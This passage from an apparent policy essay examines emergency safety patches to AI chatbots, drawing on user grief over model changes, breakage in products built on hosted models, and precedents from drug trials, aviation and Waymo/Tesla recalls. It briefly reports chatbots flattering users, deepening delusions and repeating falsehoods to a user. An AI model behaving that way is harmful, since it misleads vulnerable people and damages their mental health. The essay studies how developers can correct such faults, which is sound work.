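The option to return to the earlier version made the cold companion easier to bear, but people still mourned far more than if nothing had changed. When nothing had changed, the same offer made matters slightly worse. The researchers suggest it may have made people suspect a hidden difference between the versions. A vague notice about a safety patch could have a similar effect on users whose conversations the patch doesn't change.

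In a second experiment, 302 users imagined an improvement instead. Mourning averaged 14 for no change, 21 for a companion that understood language better, and 40 for one that could now love hundreds of other users at once. A developer therefore cannot assume that users will feel better off because a new version is safer or more capable. Another study found that people saw coldness, or the loss of erotic role-play, as a greater change to a companion's identity than the loss of facial expressions.

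Unlike the Reddit posts, these experiments can show cause and effect, but only for imagined updates. They also did not vary whether the company gave notice, so they cannot show how much of the distress comes from surprise rather than from the change itself.

### The withdrawal and retirement of GPT-4o

GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and removed the older model for most users. Users protested on X under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back as an option.

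*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) traces what happened next. On 2 September OpenAI announced that its safety router could override a user's choice of model in sensitive conversations. On 27 September Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, explained on X that the system might switch models partway through a chat. By then, these switches had become part of the dispute. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice. Four days later it also removed chatgpt-4o-latest, which gave programmers access to ChatGPT's version of the model. Programmers had no fixed copy of this later version to fall back on, because the newest snapshot of GPT-4o dated from November 2024.

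*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) examines 1,482 English-language posts from the first protest, published by 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers sorted the posts by theme. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Some posts did both. One creative professional wrote that losing the model "without prior notice is a huge blow to business". More than half of the posts fitted none of the study's themes, and people writing for an audience may exaggerate.

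Lai also examined whether people who felt forced into the change protested differently. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* (2026) reports that about half of the posts with words such as "forced" or "imposed" demanded rights, compared with 15% of posts with little or no such language. That is not very surprising, since the two complaints are nearly the same. The more informative result is that grief and attachment appeared in 13% to 17% of posts, however strongly the writer complained of coercion. If this holds more widely, better notice might make users less angry with a company without making them miss the old model any less. But Lai had few strongly worded posts and treats the pattern as suggestive.

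The reaction also varied by language. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) compared posts from the first days after the switch and found that 78% of the Japanese posts and 38% of the English posts described the loss in terms of attachment. A developer that follows only English-language complaints could badly misjudge how speakers of other languages are reacting to a patch.

Users' protests are weak evidence of whether a change was right. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), which compares generations of GPT models, cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to users' emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal. If a patch is meant to stop a chatbot from flattering people and deepening their dependence, some of the users most upset by it may be those it was meant to protect. Their distress is still real, and a developer should plan for it, but it is not evidence that the old behaviour was safe.

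### When users think they can undo the change

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, asked why people react so differently to similar events. They used a language model to search about 308,000 posts from five Reddit forums for accounts of losing an AI companion or ending the relationship. They analysed roughly 800 posts by hand, stopping when new ones added nothing to their categories.

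The researchers identified seven patterns, which depended on how human the companion seemed to the user, whom the user blamed and whether the loss looked permanent. Users who thought they could reverse a change often spent a long time trying to, by reloading old conversations or rebuilding the companion on another service. One described being "addicted" to a cycle of restoring the companion and losing it again. People who saw the loss as final were more likely to look back on the relationship and move on. Those who had ended the relationship themselves seemed to find the most closure, even when it hurt.

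Safety measures can cause the first of these reactions. Some users believed that the company had trapped an unchanged companion behind its safeguards, and asked for ways round the restrictions. One complained that important conversations kept "rerouting to the Safety model". *Negotiating Relationships with ChatGPT* (2026), based on 13 interviews, 43 survey responses and more than 41,000 Reddit posts and comments, found that after model updates people similarly wrote instructions to restore their companion's manner, or moved it to another company's AI. A patch that users see as an attack on a companion may therefore drive some of them to a service without that protection.

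The evidence on closure is weaker than it first appears. Someone asking a forum for help will naturally write as if the problem can be solved, and someone who has moved on may not post at all. Poonsiriwong and colleagues also list repeated attempts at a fix as a common response in all seven patterns, including those where the user ended the relationship, which fits poorly with their claim about closure.

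Certainty could explain why their findings seem to conflict with the experiment in which an option to return reduced mourning. Participants in the experiment knew they could have the original back, whereas many of the Reddit users were hoping for a recovery that nobody had promised. A company that knows a change is permanent can spare people some of that uncertainty by telling them so. If it does not know yet, it can give a date when it will decide.

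Poonsiriwong and colleagues recommend that companies assess the likely emotional effects of a safety measure before deploying it, introduce changes gradually and let users export their conversations. A developer in an emergency may not have time to make the change gradually, but it could still ask a psychologist to read the notice before it goes out, and keep old conversations readable.

### Products built on hosted models

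An unannounced change can also break products that companies build on a hosted model. Their software often needs replies in an exact format, such as a list of names and prices that another program can read. If a patch makes the model add a sentence of friendly advice, which a person would barely notice, that program may stop working.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) collects examples of such harm. An earlier study found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023, with no change of version. In August 2025, faults in Anthropic's systems misrouted up to 16% of requests for one Claude model and inserted stray characters into some answers. A hasty safety patch could cause the same kinds of breakage, though neither of these cases involved one.

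Changing what a model refuses to do can also break software that relies on its output. Suppose a charity uses a model to score incoming messages from one to five for urgency, so that volunteers can answer suicidal people first. The developer then patches the model to reply to any mention of suicide with a hotline number. That might be a sensible answer to give a person, but the charity's software can't use it to sort messages. The patch could leave the most urgent messages unsorted, and the charity might not find out for hours.

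A model update can also weaken safety in a product whose owner has changed nothing. *Proportional oversight for AI model updates can boost AI adoption*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the hypothetical example of a start-up whose mental health assistant begins to echo patients' wishes instead of clinical guidance after its supplier updates the model. The article also reports a review of 143 changelog entries from five AI companies between October 2023 and January 2025. Only 4.8% of the updates focused on safety and security, while 61.1% could have increased large-scale risks, for instance by adding capabilities. If those proportions still hold, companies could make an exception for emergency safety patches and still give normal notice of nearly all their updates.

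Chishti and colleagues propose that customers protect themselves with compatibility tests. The customer first writes down what the model must do, such as giving every reply in a valid format and generating code that passes certain security checks. The customer then groups its test questions by type of risk, because a good overall score can hide a complete failure in one area. If any group's score falls below its threshold, the customer holds back the new version, rewrites its prompts or switches to a fallback.

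Researchers tested seven Claude models on 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times. Code for logins and databases stayed mostly stable, but tasks that required structured data often went wrong. One model wrote JavaScript when the prompt asked for Python, and others added explanations despite being told to return only code. Several returned empty data because of security concerns. A test suite could catch all of these failures before a customer switched models.

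Such tests find only the failures that someone thought to test for. They also can't show whether a failure comes from new weights, a new safety filter or chance. In the trial, one database function passed every test with Claude Sonnet 4 and failed a security check the next day. Chishti and colleagues suspect an unannounced change, but a model's output varies from one run to the next, so a single failure is weak evidence.

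The customer also needs to be able to choose when to switch versions. A customer using a fixed snapshot can test the next version before adopting it, but if the supplier changes the live service, the customer can discover the damage only afterwards. In an emergency, the supplier is therefore better placed to run the tests. A small automated set covering common formats and legitimate sensitive requests need not delay a patch for long.

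### How to make an urgent patch less harmful

Users would probably have suffered most of these losses even with prior notice. Someone who misses a warm chatbot today would also have missed it after two weeks' warning. The research therefore gives developers little reason to delay a patch that could save lives, but much better reason to take care over what the patch changes and how they explain it.

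A narrow patch usually hurts users less than a broad one. If a chatbot encourages delusions, the developer should try to correct that without making it colder to everyone, since users in the experiments found coldness very hard to accept. A safety router is one narrow option, but switching models while a user is confiding something can feel like a rejection. The developer can soften that by keeping the tone similar and telling the user in the chat that a different model is now answering.

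A developer that announces a change as it takes effect can answer several of the questions that troubled Replika's users, including why the chatbot has changed and how long the change will last. The developer should also explain what has stayed the same, so that people whose conversations are unaffected do not look for hidden differences. Businesses need a more technical notice, sent to them directly, that lists the affected models and the types of request that may now fail. If a customer's product does not involve the dangerous behaviour, the developer may be able to keep the old snapshot running for that customer for a few more days.

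The developer should also expect some users to take the change badly. Forum moderators on Reddit posted hotline links for distressed Replika users. A company can have such help ready in the app before it deploys a patch. None of these studies counted suicide attempts or hospital admissions, so a developer has no reliable figure for how many people a patch might hurt. It will have to watch its own users for signs of crisis, from the first hours after the patch through the following days.

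## How do medicine, road vehicles and aviation allow action before notice?

People who run drug trials, airlines and car companies sometimes have to make urgent changes that could themselves do harm. Lawmakers have written rules on when they may act first and report afterwards. Several of these rules would let a company act on evidence short of proof, as an AI developer would usually have to.

### Clinical trials

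A clinical trial follows a protocol, a written plan that sets the doses, the tests and who may take part. In the EU, the sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) normally needs authorisation before substantially changing the protocol. Article 54 of the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) No 536/2014* (2014) makes an exception when an unexpected event is likely to seriously affect the balance of benefit and risk. The sponsor and the investigator, usually the doctor running the trial at one site, must then take "appropriate urgent safety measures". They must report the event and the measures through an EU portal within seven days. National authorities can later suspend the trial or order further changes.

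Suppose three participants in a clinical trial develop liver damage on the highest dose. The investigator can stop that dose the same afternoon. Another change to the protocol may already be under assessment, which would normally delay a new one. CCMO's *Urgent safety measures*, guidance from the Dutch authority on medical research, says the sponsor should still act, notify the countries involved and submit the formal modification later.

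The American rule is similar. Under section 312.30 of the Code of Federal Regulations, a sponsor may immediately make a change "intended to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects", provided it then notifies the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the ethics board that oversees the trial. Section 56.108 makes the same exception to the requirement that ethics boards approve changes in advance. The hazard need only be "apparent", so the sponsor can act without proof, but the hazard must also be immediate. A good safety motive is not enough to skip approval. UCSF's *Protocol Amendments*, a university guide, lists adding a test to reduce the risk of a side effect among the changes that normally need an amendment first.

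Section 312.30 doesn't say how many days the sponsor has to report, so universities set their own deadlines. UW–Madison IRB's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* allows five business days for device trials and fourteen for other studies. The IRB expects such changes to be rare and requires investigators to explain why the change could not wait for approval.

To protect public health, a national government in the EU can immediately suspend a medicine that is already on sale. It must give its reasons to the European Commission, the European Medicines Agency (EMA) and the other member states by the next working day, according to the EMA.

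### Drug labels

American drug companies normally need the FDA's approval before they change the safety information on a label. Under an exception in Section 314.70, a company can add or strengthen a warning immediately if it has new information and applies to the FDA at the same time. The company needs reasonable evidence that the drug causes the harm, but not proof. The FDA reviews the wording later and can reject it. A company can't use the exception to soften a warning.

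This permission can also expose a company to liability if it does nothing. Diana Levine lost her forearm to gangrene after an injection of the anti-nausea drug Phenergan. The manufacturer, Wyeth, argued that federal law had prevented it from strengthening the warning on its own initiative. The US Supreme Court disagreed in *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), because the company could have used this exception. An AI developer that can change a prompt overnight would likewise find it hard to argue that it had to wait.

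### Aircraft

In aviation, the regulator usually declares the emergency. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to correct an unsafe condition, if the condition is likely to exist or develop in other aircraft of the same design. It normally publishes a draft and invites comments first. In an emergency, it skips that step and sends the directive straight to owners and operators, who must comply from the moment they receive it. The FAA publishes the directive and takes comments afterwards.

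European regulators used the same kind of order for a software fault in November 2025. An Airbus A320 had suddenly lost altitude the month before, injuring passengers, and Airbus concluded that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in a flight-control computer. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency ordered airlines to correct the fault before the affected aircraft carried passengers again. On most of the roughly 6,000 aircraft, engineers reinstalled an earlier version of the software, which took a few hours. The airlines carried out this rollback themselves and knew what they were installing.

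An emergency directive can also be too weak if it warns users quickly but leaves the fault in place. Boeing's 737 MAX had software that could push the nose down automatically, and Boeing had left it out of the pilots' manuals. After a Lion Air crash killed 189 people in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual within three days, but the software stayed the same. A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157 people, and the FAA grounded the aircraft three days later.

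### Tesla's remote update

US carmakers can correct a safety defect without a regulator's approval, but they must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2020) gives a manufacturer five working days to file after it determines that a defect affects safety. The first report can be short, as long as it identifies the manufacturer and the vehicles and describes the defect. The company sends the remaining information once confirmed, including a chronology of the events that led to its decision.

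These rules date from a time when correcting a car usually meant a visit to a garage, but Tesla can correct its cars over the internet. In August 2021 NHTSA began investigating crashes in which Teslas using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, had hit stopped emergency vehicles. In late September Tesla sent some cars an update that made Autopilot better at detecting flashing emergency lights in the dark, but it did not file a recall.

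On 12 October 2021, NHTSA wrote to Tesla that any manufacturer must file a recall notice if it sends a remote update that "mitigates a defect that poses an unreasonable risk" to safety (NHTSA, 2021). The agency asked what incidents had prompted Tesla's own update, which cars had received it, and whether Tesla intended to file a recall notice. If not, Tesla had to give its technical or legal reasons. NHTSA also asked Tesla to assess whether the update would have changed the timing or outcome of each crash under investigation. If Tesla had answered yes, it would have had difficulty calling the update an ordinary improvement. Tesla had until 1 November to answer, and faced penalties of up to $22,992 a day for each violation if it did not.

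Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the agency clearly wanted a recall, according to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*. Later that month Tesla filed a recall for a different fault. A test version of its Full Self-Driving software had caused false collision warnings and unexpected braking. Tesla rolled it back within a day, released a corrected version and reported the defect in 11,704 cars within the week.

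The dispute was about who decides whether an update counts as a safety fix. If Tesla could call a safety fix an improvement, its duty to report the fix would depend on its own wording. An AI developer can likewise describe a safety patch as a change to its model's tone.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, files recalls for software fixes that it has often already installed. One recall, described in Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), followed an ordinary update in August 2025 that changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The cars already had a feature that moved them out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. With both in place, the system sometimes wrongly calculated that a car was blocking a stopped school bus, and the car drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

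Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case of one of its vehicles illegally passing a school bus on 22 September. On 30 October a company safety committee approved a hotfix, a patch outside the normal release schedule, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. Its Safety Board decided on a recall on 2 December, after reviewing how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The recall report is dated 10 December. Police had issued 12 citations, and there had been no collisions.

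The delay between acting and reporting has varied widely:

| Fault | First fix or restriction | Report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates, chains and similar barriers | Release of 7 November 2024 | 12 May 2025 | 186 days |
| Passing school buses | From 5 November 2025 | 10 December 2025 | 35 days |
| Driving into flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 1 May 2026 | 11 days |
| Entering freeway construction zones | 20 April 2026 at the earliest, and again on 19 May | 12 June 2026 | Up to 53 days (24 from the second restriction) |
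| Misreading police hand signals | Completed 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 13 days |
| Entering closed freeway lanes | 6 November 2026 | 19 November 2026 | 13 days |

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) is the source for the first gap. None of these gaps necessarily broke the five-day rule, because the five days start when the company determines that it has a safety defect. In the construction-zone case, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) dates that decision to 8 June, and NHTSA (2026) dates the first report to 12 June. But Waymo had already restricted freeway driving twice, after the incidents in April and again on 19 May, so it evidently thought the problem was serious. NHTSA's letter to Tesla described a stricter test, under which the five days start when a manufacturer "knew or should have known" of the defect. Without that test, a company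 could postpone the deadline by delaying its decision.

Waymo's reports have let outsiders check its fixes, and several have turned out badly. Austin's school district told NHTSA of five more school-bus incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, as Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US accident investigators, describes another on 12 January 2026. The car stopped correctly and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. The hotfix had changed the driving software, but a remote assistant's mistake could still send a car past a school bus.

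In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing it (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, 2026). If so, later changes may have solved the problem. Still, the inquiry began almost a year after the recall, and that is a long time for children to rely on a hurried repair.

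One of Waymo's two recalls of November 2026 came after a collision in which a car had followed an officer's directions and something then briefly hid the officer from view. Waymo finished the update for this problem on 6 November and filed the recall on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other recall concerned closed freeway lanes. Waymo had counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November, when it updated its software to reduce the risk. Three days later, three more cars drove into lanes that workers had coned off, according to *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026).

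California's motor vehicle department then barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo stopped freeway trips across the country. The recall covers all 4,488 of its vehicles, and at the end of November Waymo still had no permanent remedy and was keeping the cars off freeways (Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Keeping cars off freeways is a crude measure, but anyone can see whether it works. It is much harder to check, in a few days, a subtle correction to how a car or chatbot makes decisions.

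Koopman had already criticised Waymo for relying on quick repairs. In June, after the construction-zone recall, his *A Third Strike for Waymo on Failed Quick Fixes* pointed out that the company had restricted freeway driving in April and applied what it called operational mitigations, but that seven more of its cars then entered construction zones on 18 May. His criticism is a reason to restrict a system until engineers have a proper fix ready.

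Waymo's passengers receive no direct notice under these rules. The law requires manufacturers to notify owners, and Waymo states in its reports that no such notices are necessary because it owns every affected car. NHTSA (2025) has proposed that manufacturers send owners electronic notices as well as letters, but people who only ride in the cars would still not receive them. Chatbot users are in much the same position because they depend on software that someone else owns, so a rule that protected only owners would not cover them.

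### What the rules have in common

Most of these rules let a company act immediately only in narrowly defined circumstances, set a short deadline for reporting, and require a review by someone outside the company.

| Field | Trigger | Who acts, and what they skip | When they report | Later review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU drug trials | Unexpected event likely to seriously affect benefit and risk | Sponsor and investigator skip prior authorisation | Within 7 days | National authorities |
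| US drug trials | Apparent immediate hazard to participants | Sponsor skips prior review | Afterwards, with no fixed number of days | FDA and ethics board |
| US drug labels | New, reasonable evidence of harm | Manufacturer skips prior approval | When it makes the change | FDA |
| US aircraft | Unsafe condition likely in other aircraft of the design | FAA skips prior consultation | Operators receive the order directly | FAA, after public comments |
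| US vehicles | Safety defect | Manufacturer acts without needing approval | Within 5 working days of determining the defect | NHTSA |

The exception in medicine lets people skip approval. AI developers mostly don't need approval to edit a system prompt or adjust a classifier, so a developer that cited clinical trials as precedent would be claiming an exception to a rule that doesn't apply to it. To be in the same position as a trial sponsor, it would also have to accept the reporting and review that sponsors face. Some new laws require AI developers to report certain incidents, but that is different from having to report every emergency change.

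The rules also give limited support for keeping users uninformed. A participant whose doctor stops a drug knows that she has stopped taking it. Pilots receive the emergency instructions because they have to carry them out. A drug company strengthens a label so that doctors and patients will read the warning. Waymo's recalls most closely resemble a patch that users never hear about, but NHTSA publishes the recall reports.

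### How far the comparison holds

Trial participants consent individually after someone explains the risks and tells them they can leave, and they are given the name of a doctor to call. If an urgent change makes a participant worse, that doctor can examine her and adjust the treatment. A chatbot user has usually accepted only general terms of service, and nobody checks on her after a change. The medical exception is safer partly because trial participants receive this care, which a developer cannot provide just by adopting the same deadline.

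FDA (1997) describes a narrow exception to the consent requirement for emergency research, such as a trial of a treatment for cardiac arrest. It covers patients whose life-threatening condition leaves them unable to agree and who have no legal representative available. Researchers must consult the communities where the trial will take place, publish its plans and risks beforehand, and publish the results afterwards. The rule replaces some of the missing individual consent with public information. The exception is a better model than an ordinary trial for a service with hundreds of millions of users, though most of those users, unlike the patients, can read a notice.

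A driving fault is often easier to define than a harmful chatbot personality. Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its signals on, and cameras on the bus record violations. No law states how warmly a chatbot may agree with a lonely person, and the same reply could comfort one user and feed another's delusion. A developer that reports "excessive agreement" as a defect therefore tells the regulator much less than Waymo did about school buses.

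However, the contrast is smaller than it looks. Waymo's Safety Board compared the company's cars with human drivers before deciding on a recall, and in the January incident five other vehicles passed the same bus. People can reasonably disagree about how much better than human drivers a driverless car has to be. Regulators also manage with vague standards such as "unreasonable risk". A chatbot developer can often name a specific behaviour within the broader fault, such as encouraging people to stop prescribed medicine without seeing a doctor, and test for it before and after a patch.

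Checking whether a patch worked would still be harder for an AI model than for a car. Austin's schools counted 19 violations by Waymo cars without data from the company. Conversations with a model are private, so a regulator would depend mostly on the developer's own records. The vehicle rules also apply to products that have left the manufacturer's direct control, whereas a hosted model stays under the developer's direct control. If lawmakers copied that wording for AI, they would exempt hosted models, which developers can change overnight.

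## What conditions should limit the exception, and who should decide?

AI developers mostly write their own emergency rules, whereas legislators wrote those for drug trials and cars. Much therefore depends on what each company decides before an emergency. O'Brien and colleagues published an early proposal for how to prepare, the deployment-corrections framework, in September 2023.

### The deployment-corrections framework

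The framework has five kinds of restriction: limits on who can use a model, how often they can use it, what it can do, and what it can be used for, with shutdown as the last resort. Developers can combine them, such as by restricting most customers while keeping emergency services on an approved list.

The work has four stages. During preparation, the developer considers what could go wrong, sets the thresholds that will trigger a restriction and writes a plan that gives each team a job. During monitoring, it watches the live model for those triggers and sorts real incidents from false alarms. During execution, it first acts quickly to stop the harm spreading (containment), then fixes the cause (remediation). During recovery, it tests the repair, decides whether to restore full service and works out why its earlier checks missed the fault.

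In one of the framework's examples, the threshold is clear evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen. Staff then call an emergency meeting, restrict the current model to safety-critical customers and move everyone else to the previous generation until they have a fix. A company that has set its threshold beforehand will find it harder to justify avoiding an expensive restriction or imposing a convenient one.

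The plan should also make clear who may decide. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a model that starts hijacking other users' requests at one in the morning. By five, the security team knows something is badly wrong, but the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team leader checks the plan and shuts the model down without waiting for them.

Several people can share the power to stop an operation. Any worker on a Toyota production line can halt it by pulling the Andon cord. Amazon lets customer-support agents withdraw a product after reports of defects.

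Customers that use a model for safety-critical work need a fallback, such as an older model, ordinary software or human staff, and O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require one. For example, a charity that uses a chatbot to sort messages from suicidal people could arrange for volunteers to sort the messages by hand.

The framework needs some adapting for emergency safety patches. O'Brien and colleagues had in mind catastrophes on the scale of several million deaths, and were unsure whether corrections would suit harms that build up without an obvious incident. A chatbot that slowly deepens someone's delusions causes this kind of harm. O'Brien and colleagues also left open how a company should divide authority among its staff.

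### What developers have committed to

In the 2023 draft of its main safety policy, OpenAI promised safety drills and a fast-track emergency process, which an internal Safety Advisory Group would maintain. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the same group recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company is now rewriting the policy because its models are approaching or reaching the policy's most serious thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

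OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a section on detecting, investigating and reporting critical safety incidents. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, automated monitoring, employees or users can flag an incident, and a response team then assesses its cause and scope and contains it.

The same policy defines a systemic risk as one that could foreseeably cause more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A chatbot fault could contribute to hundreds of deaths without meeting that definition, because the deaths would occur in separate incidents. OpenAI's response plan may well cover such a fault anyway, but staff couldn't use the definition to judge how serious the fault is.

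Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has a similar focus. It deals with catastrophic risks, such as threats to human existence, and leaves other concerns to the company's usage policy and its research on social effects. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if a model needed stronger safeguards that were not ready. It also promised to develop internal procedures for incidents. The first promise is close to a commitment to use stopgaps, but it applied only to models with dangerous capabilities.

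*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison of twelve developers' policies by the AI evaluation group METR, lists capability thresholds among the elements they share. These are points at which a model's abilities would pose a severe risk and require new protections. Such thresholds suit dangers like bioweapons, where the risk depends on what the model can do. Flattering someone with psychosis takes little ability, so a weak model can do it as easily as a strong one.

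Large developers have procedures for emergencies, but their published thresholds are much less useful to an engineer who discovers that a chatbot is encouraging a few people a week to harm themselves and needs to know whether that justifies changing the model that night.

### Nine conditions

The nine conditions below are meant to answer that engineer's question. A developer should be able to meet all of them before the patch goes live, except independent review, which happens afterwards.

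| Condition | What it requires | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | Staff reproduce the dangerous behaviour, or receive matching reports from unconnected people | O'Brien and colleagues recommend thresholds; this particular one is an inference |
| Grave harm | Death or serious injury is a realistic result | Inference from the higher thresholds in developers' policies |
| Urgency | People would probably come to harm during a normal notice period | The American rule on drug trials |
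| No milder effective step | Nothing gentler would work in time | Inference from Mill's bridge and from the range of restrictions in the 2023 framework |
| Narrowest scope | The patch changes as few conversations as it can while still working | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Minimum testing | Staff check that the patch works and look for side effects | Official guidance on security patches; the choice of tests is an inference |
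| Named approver | One person has the authority and answers for the decision | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Expiry date | By a fixed day, the developer must renew, replace or remove the patch | Inference |
| Independent review | Someone outside the team examines the decision afterwards | Rules in medicine and transport; O'Brien and colleagues suggest outside reviewers |

A threshold of death or serious injury is far lower than one of 50 deaths in a single incident, but it can be lower because adding a sentence to some replies is far milder than withdrawing a model. The threshold should cover serious psychiatric harm, such as a psychotic episode that puts someone in hospital. It still excludes most faults, such as a chatbot becoming rude or bad at arithmetic. For those, the developer can give normal notice, even if the wait is embarrassing.

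Urgency depends on the danger to users, whoever is to blame for it. A company that ignored a warning for a month should still be free to patch without prior notice, because its users are in as much danger as if the warning had arrived that morning. The reviewer should treat the lost month as a separate failure.

A company could also come to depend on the exception. David Robinson, who says he led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports for major launches, resigned in 2026. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes his argument that OpenAI's approach of looking for problems and improving its guardrails in response "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". OpenAI replied that it continues to improve its safety measures. Some failures after release are unavoidable, since no test covers everything people will ask. But a developer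 that declares an emergency every few weeks is probably testing too little before release and should slow its releases.

A developer can make a patch milder by choosing a different kind of measure, such as adding a helpline number to the model's normal reply, or narrower by applying it to fewer conversations. A milder patch can affect more conversations, since a mild change to the system prompt affects everyone, while a blunt refusal may affect only a few flagged messages. A developer should usually prefer a mild change in a few conversations, if it can find one that works.

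Sometimes it can't, because no classifier recognises the dangerous conversations. The developer may then have to change the model for everyone.

### What counts as credible evidence?

Users may notice a fault before the developer does. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* that in March 2025, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who thought ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. They found that OpenAI was then searching chats for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for self-harm or distress. A threshold based on flagged chats would have missed the problem, because nobody was flagging the relevant ones.

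Developers that do search for distress can flag more users wrongly than correctly, because the cases they are looking for are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users in a given week, or 1,500 in every million, have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A classifier that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 1,350 people correctly and almost 10,000 by mistake, so only about one flag in eight would be right. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for rare diseases, and accepts some false alarms to find more real cases.

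Even accurate flags show only that suicidal people are using the chatbot. To learn whether the chatbot is making things worse, staff have to read its replies and preferably compare them with those of an earlier version. This takes a lot of people, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that could not keep up with the disturbing messages.

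Doctors can provide evidence that someone was actually hurt, which a classifier can't. Reports of the same advice from the same chatbot are strong evidence when they come from doctors at different hospitals, who are unlikely to have made the same mistake independently. Judging a transcript is harder. When clinicians rated ChatGPT's replies for OpenAI, they agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A developer should therefore ask several clinicians whether a reply is dangerous, since they are likely to disagree more about which reply would be ideal.

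Lawsuits often come long after the conversations they describe, and lawyers choose which passages to quote. Still, a developer may first learn from a complaint which conversations to examine. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, studied the complete chats of Allan Brooks, who had no history of mental illness and spiralled into paranoia for about three weeks while using ChatGPT. Fortune (2025) reports that Adler's analysis revealed previously unknown facts about the case, including repeated falsehoods from ChatGPT. Engineers can also replay a full log to see whether the current model still goes wrong after hundreds of messages, which a short test would miss.

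How much evidence a developer needs depends on how much harm the patch would cause and prevent. A patch is worth making when the probability that the fault is real is greater than the harm the patch causes divided by the harm it would prevent. For the earlier example of a patch that causes 25 harms to prevent 50, the probability must be above 50%. If engineers can narrow the patch so that it causes only 5 harms, a probability above 10% is enough. O'Brien and colleagues similarly recommend a low threshold for gentle responses, such as filtering, and a high one for shutdown.

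O'Brien and colleagues warn that staff who see too many false alarms will start to assume that every alert is false. False alarms also harm users, as when a filter flags a nurse's question or a novelist's scene as a crisis. But a developer that raises its thresholds to avoid false alarms will miss more real emergencies. Chakarian, in *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents*, reported on such a failure in October 2026.

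### A fast stopgap, then a tested repair

A developer can seldom make a change that is both quick and thoroughly tested, so it often makes a quick stopgap first and a thoroughly tested repair later. These correspond to containment and remediation in O'Brien and colleagues' framework. OpenAI took both steps with GPT-4o in April 2025, when it edited the prompt and then replaced the model.

The stopgap still needs some testing. In an hour or two, engineers can run a few hundred conversations that used to go wrong and a few hundred ordinary ones that the patch shouldn't affect. If 300 tests of the dangerous situation produce no bad replies, the true rate is probably below 1%, because no failures in *n* tests gives 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. A test this small can catch a patch that doesn't work or that ruins ordinary answers, but it can't rule out a bad reply in one conversation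 in a thousand. Staff therefore need to watch the live service closely afterwards.

OpenAI followed the same pattern in autumn 2025, using its safety router as the stopgap for users in distress. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduced, Nick Turley explained that the router worked one message at a time, that each switch was temporary and that ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. The retrained default model followed on 3 October.

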